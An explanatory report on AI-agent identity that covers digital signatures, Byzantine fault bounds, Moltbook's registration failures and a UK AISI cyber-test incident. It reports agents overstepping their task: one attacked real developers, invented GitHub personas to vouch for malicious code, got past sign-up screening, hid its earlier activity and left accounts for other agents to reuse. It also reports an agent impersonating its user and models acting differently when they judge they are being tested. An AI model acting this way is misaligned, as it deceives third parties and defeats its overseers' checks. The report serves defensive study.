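# Stopping AI agents from impersonating users or inventing other agents

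## What it takes to know who an agent is

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a code repository, an email account or a payment account. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a more practical test to select 30 prominent products. Among other things, an agent had to make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer and handle instructions that leave details open. The index found that most of these products do not disclose to users or third parties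 by default that they are AI.

Someone who deals with an account online may not know whether a person or an agent is operating it. This leads to two separate problems, impersonation and fabricated peers. Impersonation means acting under the identity of a particular person or agent without being that party. A fabricated peer is an account or agent that looks independent but belongs to a party already taking part, so that one party acts under several names.

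### One false name, or many names with one controller

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard he had listed on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026) reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse messaged "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account without his knowledge. The buyer had no reason to doubt the message, since it came from the seller's real account.

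*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) formally defines impersonation as an agent presenting a valid proof for an identifier registered to someone else. It defines authorisation separately, requiring that the user owns the agent, has granted it a given permission for a period that includes the present, and has not revoked the grant. Robb had asked Muse to bargain for him, so Muse arguably had some authority to make a deal, but it still impersonated him when it wrote as though he were standing at the door.

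The usual remedy is to give each agent its own name. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, warns that people now commonly give agents their own passwords, which lets the agents pass as their users. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of whoever operates it. (A credential is data, usually signed, that lets its holder prove a claim such as a name or a permission.) Many organisations don't do this yet. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, a figure it cites from elsewhere, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. These keys are fixed strings of characters that give anyone who has them access to a service.

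*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack that would still be possible if every organisation took this advice and no agent could use another party's name. One agent registers four times, and its identities A, B and C report good dealings with its identity D. All four credentials are genuine, but a buyer who sees three satisfied customers is seeing the seller three times. This is a Sybil attack, a term that became standard after a 2002 paper by the computer scientist John Douceur. A login check cannot catch it because the check compares one presenter with one name and does not show that several names belong to the same agent.

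### What a valid signature proves

Most proposals for agent identity rest on digital signatures. Chen, Moody and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, set out the methods that the US government approves. The general procedure has three steps:

1. The signer generates a key pair, which consists of a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have.
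2. To sign a message, the signer runs it through a hash function, which condenses it into a short digest, and computes the signature from the digest and the private key.
3. The recipient computes the digest afresh from the message and tests it against the signature with the public key. If anyone has altered the message or used a different private key, the test fails.

In the scheme that NIST specifies, only the holder of the private key can sign, but anyone can verify. This works only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one, as a simpler scheme from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) shows. In that scheme, a processor signs a number M by multiplying it by a secret odd number K and keeping the remainder after division by P, a power of two. If P = 16, K = 3 and M = 5, the signature is 15. A checker who knows 11, the inverse of 3 in this arithmetic, computes 15 × 11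 = 165, which leaves remainder 5 and so confirms the message. A processor that fails at random will produce the right signature only about once in 16 tries, and a larger P can make this as rare as needed. But anyone who knows 11 can easily calculate 3 and forge signatures. Lamport, Shostak and Pease offered the scheme only for random malfunction, and wrote that signing becomes a problem for cryptography when a "malicious intelligence" guides the faulty machine.

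With a sound scheme, a valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this message at some point. Anyone can copy an old message and its signature and send them again, so the signature does not prove that the message was signed just now. Lamport and colleagues added sequence numbers for this reason. *AgentDID* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents, has the verifying agent issue a challenge that the other agent must answer.

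The signature also doesn't show who has the key. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that authentication by key doesn't guarantee who the human operator is or that the agent's code is intact. Keys can leak, and owners can lend or sell them. The 1982 paper already allowed for this by assuming that nobody can forge a loyal participant's signature but that traitors can forge each other's. API keys and many access tokens are weaker still, because the holder presents the secret itself instead of using it to compute an answer. NIST warns that any person or program that obtains one can present it.

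A signature can be valid even if the signed statement is false, so it doesn't show that the signer is honest. It also helps only if someone checks it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an experiment in which language-model agents had a working way to authenticate each other but occasionally agreed to skip it. Having ordinary software enforce the check seems safer than leaving it to the model's judgement.

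### Four things a check can establish

An agent can be "verified" in at least four senses, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

A website can check that a visitor is the same party as before without knowing anybody's name. It stores the visitor's public key at first contact and asks for a fresh signature on each later visit. The signature shows only that the key is the same, so the check can't detect whether the key has passed to someone else.

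A checker may also want to establish that an agent is a different party from the others. Signatures can't show this, because one computer can generate any number of key pairs. People can be told apart by their bodies, but agents have no equivalent. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can copy them and run many instances at once. Some infrastructure issues a separate short-lived certificate to each running process, which distinguishes thousands of instances, but one party may still control them all. *Toward Web 4.0* suggests that an agent's uniqueness would have to refer to its model, its operator and its declared capabilities, which leaves open how to verify the operator.

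An agent can also act through delegation, in which a named principal grants it limited powers and the agent keeps its own identity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes the underlying step as identity binding, in which a checker authenticates a legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions, without necessarily making the identity public. When an agent passes work to further agents, each grant should be narrower than the one before. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed standard yet verifies such chains over several steps. Delegation can also help with fabricated peers. If every agent must name its principal, a platform can count principals instead of agents, but the value of that count depends on how many principals one party can set up or recruit.

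Finally, a check can establish that a particular program is running on a distant machine, usually through remote attestation, which is a statement signed by the machine's hardware. This gives limited assurance about how the program will behave, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

The identities A to D in the earlier example could pass three of these checks without faking anything. Each could hold the same key as yesterday, carry a valid grant from its principal and run an approved model. They would fail only a check of whether they are different parties.

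### Why the number of names matters

Many systems reach decisions by counting participants, and the classical theory of such systems shows exactly how many dishonest participants they can tolerate. Lamport and his co-authors posed the problem as a story about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

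With three generals and one traitor, this is impossible if messages carry no signatures. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports having heard "retreat". Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

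The proof then extends to larger groups. Imagine a method that let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could use it by each acting out a third of the larger group. The single traitor among them would act out at most f of the imagined generals, which the method can handle by assumption, so three generals could cope with one traitor after all. That contradicts the first result. The number of participants n and the number of faulty ones f must therefore satisfy

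n ≥ 3f + 1.

A group of ten can tolerate three faulty participants, since 3 × 3 + 1 = 10, but it would need thirteen to tolerate four. If one dishonest party controls four of the ten names, the guarantee fails, even though the other six parties are loyal. The dishonest party may not get its way, but no method of this kind can rule that out. The proof relies on the fact that one traitor playing f roles does as much damage as f traitors.

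Defenders are worse off when newcomers can join freely. If an attacker adds k names to a group of h honest participants, the total is h + k, and the guarantee fails once k reaches a third of that total, or k ≥ h/2. For example, 50 fabricated peers are enough to break the guarantee for a group of 100 honest participants.

Signatures relax the bound, but the number of names a party holds still matters. If every order is signed, a commander who sends contradictory orders has signed both, and the lieutenants can compare them. Lamport and colleagues showed that loyal lieutenants can then agree on a commander's order however many traitors there are. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, Pease, Shostak and Lamport, found that 2f + 1 processors are enough with signatures, which covers four faulty names in ten but not five. If the group decides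 by majority vote, a party with six of the ten names wins, however carefully everyone has checked the signatures.

These results also assume that the first problem has a solution, because the unsigned version requires that a faulty processor cannot impersonate a working one. Designers must also choose f in advance. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects that the number of compromised agents in a network of language-model agents can change while the system runs, and that the agents' variable outputs make faulty behaviour hard to recognise.

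### Honest computation and the cost of a convincing fake

The Byzantine results assume that "a loyal general correctly executes his algorithm", but assume nothing about traitors. Many other designs extend this trust to every participant. Honest computation is the assumption that participants run the agreed software and report truthfully. Either part can fail without the other. A machine may run the right program on invented data, or a participant may state its own preferences truthfully but alter the messages it passes on for others.

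Research on distributed algorithms treats the two halves separately. *Fast, Fair and Truthful Distributed Stable Matching for Common Preferences* (2024) concerns procedures that pair participants according to their stated preferences. It seeks rules under which nobody gains by misstating their preferences, and assumes that the algorithm then runs as designed. *Designing Local Distributed Mechanisms* (2024) also studies the case where participants execute the algorithm themselves and choose which messages to send, so they cannot trust anything a neighbour relays about the network. Useful procedures still exist, but they guarantee only that following the rules is a participant's best choice if the others follow them too. This guarantee does not cover the case where one controller runs several of the neighbours and has them all deviate together.

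Even some defences against faulty agents assume that agents report truthfully. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises CP-WBFT, a recent method that favours answers in which language-model agents report high confidence. A dishonest agent can report any confidence it likes. *AgentDID*, by contrast, does not accept an agent's account of its own running state without verification.

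Honest computation is easier to defend inside a company that installs the agents and controls the systems they use, because an agent from elsewhere runs whatever its operator chose to install. NIST's project is starting inside companies, and Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of its first effort. In November 2026, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), still listed the project as soliciting comments.

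Defences often also assume that making a convincing fake takes money or time. A phone number or a payment card costs money, and writing a plausible history of posts used to take a person hours. A capable agent, meaning one that can plan over many steps, write convincingly, open accounts and spend money or computing power, replaces most of those hours with computation. It must still pay any fee charged for each name. If each name costs c, breaking the unsigned Byzantine guarantee against h honest participants costs about c × h/2. With a thousand honest participants, that is $2,500 at $5 a name and $25 at five cents.

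We can therefore ask of any defence who must be honest, what must be scarce, and what passing proves. A signature requires the owner to guard the private key and the checker to have the right public key. Knowledge of the private key must be scarce, and passing proves that someone used it. Byzantine agreement without signatures requires more than two-thirds of the names to belong to participants who follow the rules, so names must be scarce. Success proves that these participants hold the same value, which may still be false if its source was faulty.

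## The UK test in which an agent invented supporters for its own code

In July 2026 an AI agent proposed a malicious change to open-source software and then used invented people to vouch for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced AI models, was running the agent on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week after the discovery, nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. The agent used the fake identities to finish a task that AISI had set for other purposes.

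### The test and the sequence of events

AISI tests how well models can attack computer systems in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In each run an agent works alone over many steps to find a protected piece of data. The July exercise compared an older range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. It stresses that the public does not get the models in this form. The difference between the tested and released versions is smaller for Mythos 5 than for most models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic's invited customers also receive it without the filters built into Fable 5, its general-release sibling.

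In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 were spread over nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. The other five models took no such action in their combined 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent events.

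That agent ran for 34.5 hours, according to Socket's *UK Cyber Test*. It searched the public internet for words connected with the fictional range and found, by coincidence, two developers and a software project unrelated to AISI. It wrongly concluded that getting its own code into the project would give it access to the simulated network. Tampering with software to reach its users is called a supply-chain attack.

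A Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026) identifies the project as myNetwork, a program for scanning networks, and reconstructs the exchange from archived messages. The project was on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can submit a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainer accepts or rejects. The agent submitted one from an account under an invented name. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, publicly warned that the pull request contained hidden malware. The agent replied from the same account that the change was harmless. It then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to agree with itself and press the maintainer to accept the change.

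AISI reports that after the public challenge, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons". AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from this or any of the other actions.

### What stopped the malicious code

Two strangers on GitHub were telling the maintainer that the malicious code was safe, and one was saying that it was not. The maintainer could ignore the majority because the code was open to inspection. AISI reports that a member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment built for handling dangerous software. This was probably Demir, although the Reuters story doesn't mention the isolated environment. Reuters reports that the agent's detailed rebuttals made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly, and that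 he asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his suspicions before he held firm.

Reviewing content in this way does not require knowing who anyone is. A reviewer who reads malicious code correctly will reject it whether one account endorses it or fifty do. In the terms of the Byzantine results, extra names do not help an attacker as long as nobody counts them. Review also does not rely on the other party's software or honesty, so it can work against a capable agent.

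However, it requires something that a reviewer can inspect. A maintainer can read code, but a buyer cannot inspect a seller's past deliveries and has to rely on other customers' reports. Review also depends on the reviewer's skill and patience, while an agent can keep submitting. If a reviewer has a 95% chance of catching each malicious change, independently of the others, the chance of catching all of 20 attempts is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so at least one would probably succeed. AISI describes the margin between failure and success in several of its cases as narrow, because it rested on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

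On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test system. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious pull request, and had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so some of it had lasted up to three days. General network monitoring had detected the traffic, not the false identities, so an agent that invented the same people without producing unusual traffic might not have triggered the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

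### What the invented accounts had already passed

The accounts were real GitHub accounts. The agent got past a sign-up test meant to keep out automated programs. According to the agent's working notes, GitHub immediately suspended its first two accounts because of the email addresses behind them, and the third attempt succeeded. So the agent needed about three attempts to get an identity past GitHub's screening, which is a small obstacle for an agent with 34 hours to work.

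Passing these checks showed that the account holder could complete a sign-up, but not that Lena Brandt existed or that her account and the one that had submitted the code had different controllers. The supporters were invented, so stronger login security would not have helped.

The incident also showed that more than one agent could use the same account. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used the accounts. To anyone else on the site, each account would have looked like the same party as before.

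AISI notified GitHub of the incident before going public, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. The two organisations then worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and tell the affected users. GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the fake personas under its policies on deceptive behaviour and hacking. Whoever controls a suspended account can still create another, so suspension deters only to the extent that a replacement is difficult to create. In this case the agent was considering a replacement before it lost the account.

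### Replaying the attack with better information

At first, AISI could not tell whether the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. During the run it had called them "personas" and said they were part of the exercise. If it had been mistaken, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident at AISI without an internet connection.

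When an agent's record of a long task grows too long for the model to handle, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the account under attack was older than the exercise, that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. They let the model resume work from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another AI model simulated the responses of the internet and other tools. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer. They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

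With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications in place. The researchers counted preparing, attempting or completing a harmful action as continuing.

They then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 31%. The other 22 samples suggest that a plain prohibition works far better than listing facts and leaving the model to draw the conclusion itself. AISI had given no such prohibition in July. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that operators usually state limits in the instructions at the start of a task, where a model might follow them more reliably than in a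 summary.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was one of six models, out of seven in the main comparison, that frequently continued the attack under conditions in which they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The others were Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

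Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. The researchers listed 15 types of argument that they judged clearly invalid. The most common, which appeared in 90% of its responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude as an assistant, so its presence does not help distinguish a person from a simulation. All 15 types of argument favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, and the model used more of them as the attack went on. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have rewarded conclusions that allowed a task to go ahead. This remains a hypothesis because they had no detailed information about the training.

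These results are evidence against safeguards that only ask an agent about its own conduct. A platform could require every agent to declare that its endorsements are independent, but a model may answer correctly and then act differently when it returns to its task. Reading the model's written reasoning is better but still incomplete. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the samples in which it attacked contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made the action sound legitimate.

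### Attack rates in 100 simulated scenarios

The replays began from a single unusual run, so the researchers also tested eight models in 100 varied scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target and a summary of failed attempts to solve it. Another AI model again simulated the surroundings. The researchers recorded how far each model went towards attacking a third party, from investigating one to trying to deliver malicious code. When a model did not go through with an attack, they also recorded the main type of reason it gave in its reasoning.

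| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
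| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical barriers |

The delivery rates can understate how often a model invents a person. Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of its runs but created a fake identity in 27% of them. Many of its runs ended early because it reached the limit on how much text it could handle, so both figures might have been higher with a higher limit.

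Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of zero, but the last column shows that GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack seemed impractical. It might therefore attack more often if the obstacles were lower or its abilities greater. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The obstacles included identity checks. In one simulated run, Mythos 5 abandoned its plan after failing to get an email account and pass GitHub's sign-up test. Sign-up checks can therefore stop some attacks that training has failed to prevent, at least until models learn to pass them.

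GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because its reasoning correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and the model might behave differently on the real internet. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which reports the model's pre-release tests, still treats the result as a concern because the simulated instructions did not permit the attacks. Mythos 5's result is easier to interpret because it stated in fewer than 10% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

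### Better training or better recognition of tests

Anthropic assessed the July incident separately from AISI, and both published their findings on the same day in October. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they differ on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

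The reasons in the table are part of the evidence that training caused the improvement. Mythos 5 mostly stopped when it met an obstacle, whereas Anthropic's newer models mostly stopped because the attack was harmful or outside the task, as they should if training had succeeded. However, a model that suspects its conduct is being tested could well write the same reasons, and the newer models suspected this much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the improvement to training.

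Anthropic's own audits also show that its models sometimes choose differently when they think they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects figures from the company's documentation for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for not reporting in which direction the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, a low rate of misconduct in a test is weak evidence about conduct elsewhere.

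Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered malicious code in the 100 scenarios, yet both frequently continued the attack in the replays, where they took over the July run. The replays used a broader measure that also counted preparations. They also gave the model a working false account, a harmful message already posted in the project's public discussion, and a plan for what to do next. A model that would rarely start such a scheme may still continue one that an earlier agent began. This could matter in practice, because agents in the July test reused each other's accounts.

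### Relying on the agent's own training

Training is the only defence in this case that acts on the agent before it does anything, and a large effect is plausible. If the drop from 60% to below 1% is even partly real, it prevents more false identities than GitHub's screening of new accounts did. But small rates add up. At 0.3% per run, the chance of at least one attack in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The rate in everyday use should be much lower, because the scenarios are more tempting than ordinary work, but agents also carry out far more than 1,000 tasks. Opus 5.5's result of zero in 300 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1% if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent because the researchers ran each scenario three times.

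A more basic problem is that training by one developer gives no protection against an agent that runs on another developer's model. Someone who wants false supporters can choose whichever model is most likely to produce them. The maintainer of myNetwork could not see which model was behind an account, or whether there was a model at all, and Demir believed he was arguing with a human. To rely on training, the people these agents contact would have to assume that parties they cannot identify are running their agents honestly.

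Operators are in a better position, because they control the machines on which their agents run. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models "behave as expected". It paused its riskiest cyber tests and, as *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes, tightened control over internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and revised how it designs the tests and their environments. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluations. Such controls can keep an agent from reaching GitHub even when its training fails, but they protect outsiders only if the operator chooses to install them.

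## Moltbook: a network where new identities were free

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents could post, comment and vote, while people were only supposed to watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. According to Willison's blog, these agents fetched instructions from the site every four hours and followed them. By 31 January the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day, according to Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). An agent needed little more than a name to join, whereas GitHub's sign-up checks at least delayed the agent in the UK test.

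### How an agent joined

An early copy of the instructions that Moltbook gave to agents sets out the procedure:

1. The agent sent the site a name and a short description of what it did.
2. The site returned an API key, a link and a verification code.
3. The agent passed the link to its owner, who claimed the agent by posting a verification message on X, formerly Twitter.

The site issued the key at once. HOL, a service that registers agents on several networks, notes in its guide *Moltbook Registration* that a new agent stayed in a "pending claim" state until its owner posted the message. Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) allowed each X account to claim one agent.

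A completed claim showed that someone with access to an X account had called the agent theirs. It did not show who that person was, whether they had other X accounts, or whether a model was writing the agent's posts.

### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

On 31 January the cloud security firm Wiz discovered that anyone on the internet could read Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the database's table of owners held only about 17,000 people. That is roughly 88 agents per owner.

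This average doesn't show how the agents were distributed among owners. If one owner had registered a million of them, the rest would have averaged about 29. It may also not reflect how many agents owners had. Under the rule of one agent per X account, 17,000 owners with one account each could have claimed only 17,000 agents, leaving almost 99% of registrations without a confirmed owner. But Li writes that one human account could control hundreds of agents, so the site may not have enforced its rule. Figures from March suggest that the large majority of agents were unclaimed. Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’* reports that the site then claimed to have 2.8 million agents, and that owners had verified just under 200,000 of them on X, or about 7%.

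Most registered agents also seem to have been inactive. Li's two weeks of data contain posts or comments from 55,932 agents, less than 4% of the 1.5 million registered. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses a much larger set of over 4 million posts and counts about 185,000 active agents.

A person can have many agents without deceiving anyone. They might use one for email and another for programming. Moltbook also displayed owners' X names on agents' profiles, so a reader could in principle see that two agents had the same owner. Agents become fabricated peers only when their owner passes them off as independent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites the Wiz count as "some evidence of identity fabrication", but the evidence is weak because the count doesn't show what the agents did.

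### Three failures and three different checks

Fortune (2026) quoted Wiz's conclusion that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", and suggested that this alone could deflate the excitement about Moltbook. But we cannot tell who wrote the posts from the number of agents per owner, because an owner may dictate every word or leave the agents to run by themselves, whether they have one agent or 88. Wiz had found three separate problems.

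**Mass registration.** Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, so one person could create millions automatically. If the site had allowed ten new agents a day from each internet connection, someone with one connection would have needed 27 years to register 100,000. Someone with a thousand connections would have needed only ten days, so a firmer check would have been to withhold the key until an owner had claimed the agent, and to apply the limit to claims.

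The open database contained the API keys of every registered agent, including the best-known ones. Anyone who copied a key could impersonate that agent by posting and sending messages from its account. A limit on registrations would not have prevented this, because the attacker needed no new account. The basic remedy was to restrict access to the database. Digital signatures would have reduced the damage, because the site would have had to store only public keys. Wiz could also alter existing posts. Signatures on the posts would have revealed such changes to any reader who had obtained the public keys from outside the site.

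Moltbook closed the holes within about three hours of Wiz's first message. But any keys already copied would still have worked, so it also had to replace them. Li reports that the site reset every agent's key during a shutdown of about 44 hours.

**Humans posting as agents.** Anyone with an agent's key could use it to post their own writing to the site. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune that there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. People who used their own agents' keys misled readers about who had written the text, but they didn't steal an identity or create an extra one.

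This problem is the hardest to check for. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) found that accounts had to solve a puzzle before posting, but a person could solve it by hand or give it to a language model. Remote attestation could in principle show that a model had produced a post, but not whether the owner had told it what to write. No check on the site could have caught the screenshots, either. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that many of the most popular posts on X about Moltbook turned out to be fake.

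### How much of the activity was independent

Li tried to separate agents that ran by themselves from those that people were prompting. An OpenClaw agent wakes on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt it at any time. Li therefore measured how regularly each account posted, using the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ mean interval.

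Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18, while intervals of 0.5, 1, 2 and 20.5 hours give about 1.4. Li treated accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

These percentages are less informative than they look, because a simple script on a timer posts regularly even if a person wrote all its text. The accounts in Li's autonomous group posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours wakes only six times a day. If it posted twice each time it woke, the intervals between its posts would be uneven, so many of these accounts were probably running on a faster timer.

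An independent agent can also look irregular, because it may decide not to post. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts one time in four therefore scores about 0.87 and counts as unclear. To score below 0.5, it would have to post more than three times in four. The shutdown could have a larger effect if the calculation includes it. Ten intervals of four hours and one of 44 hours give a CoV of about 1.5, which would put a perfectly punctual agent in the human-influenced group.

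Li's main evidence for the method is what happened after the shutdown, when owners had to give their agents new keys. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes to mean that people returned first. But Li contradicts this elsewhere in the paper, writing that scheduled agents resumed before their owners did because they needed no manual work, and uses this to explain why the autonomous share reached 47.9% in the days after the restart. Li found no association between the timing and either promotional wording or the owners' X profiles.

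So the share of independent activity remains unknown. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that it is hard to tell from public traces alone how far agents were acting on their own decisions. The line between independent and directed activity is also blurred. People write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, as 10a Labs points out, so an agent that nobody prompts is still following its owner's instructions.

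The evidence for coordinated accounts is better. Li found that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those in the initial data. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Nearly all of this activity happened on 5 February. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts, but concedes that their comments, which were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, could also point to several operators. 10a Labs separately identified two spam campaigns, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute.

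### A new owner and new terms

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* quotes Meta praising the way the site connected agents through an "always-on directory".

In a later copy of its instructions, Moltbook also required owners to verify an email address before posting the message on X. It is easy to get many email addresses, so this step helps owners manage their accounts more than it limits how many agents they can have.

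The terms changed more. The January version made agents responsible for what they posted and asked owners to monitor them. A few days after the purchase, new terms placed full responsibility on users, according to Digital Today. They also deny agents any legal standing, according to AI News. But Moltbook can hold owners responsible only if it knows who they are, and on the March figures, about 93% of its agents had no verified owner.

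### The controls proposed in August 2026

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, proposes several controls for networks where agents meet strangers. Moltbook's numbers give some idea of how each would have worked there.

One proposal is to give each person at most one root credential, from which all their agents' identities would derive. If a single owner had registered 500,000 of Moltbook's 1.5 million agents, that owner would hold a third of the votes in a vote among agents, enough to break the Byzantine guarantee, but only one of 17,000 votes in a vote among owners. The proposal depends on proof that each owner is a distinct person, and according to the framework, the usual evidence, such as state documents or phone numbers, is not easy to scale. It would also not have stopped people from posting as agents, because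 they are real people and would pass the check.

Under the framework, every agent should also have a visible link to an accountable principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same one. Moltbook's claims on X were a rough version of this, but they were optional in practice and identified an X account rather than a person. The rule of one agent per X account may have worked against the aim, because anyone who wanted two verified agents had to use two X accounts, which hid that the agents had the same owner. Letting owners register as many agents as they like under one name would be more useful.

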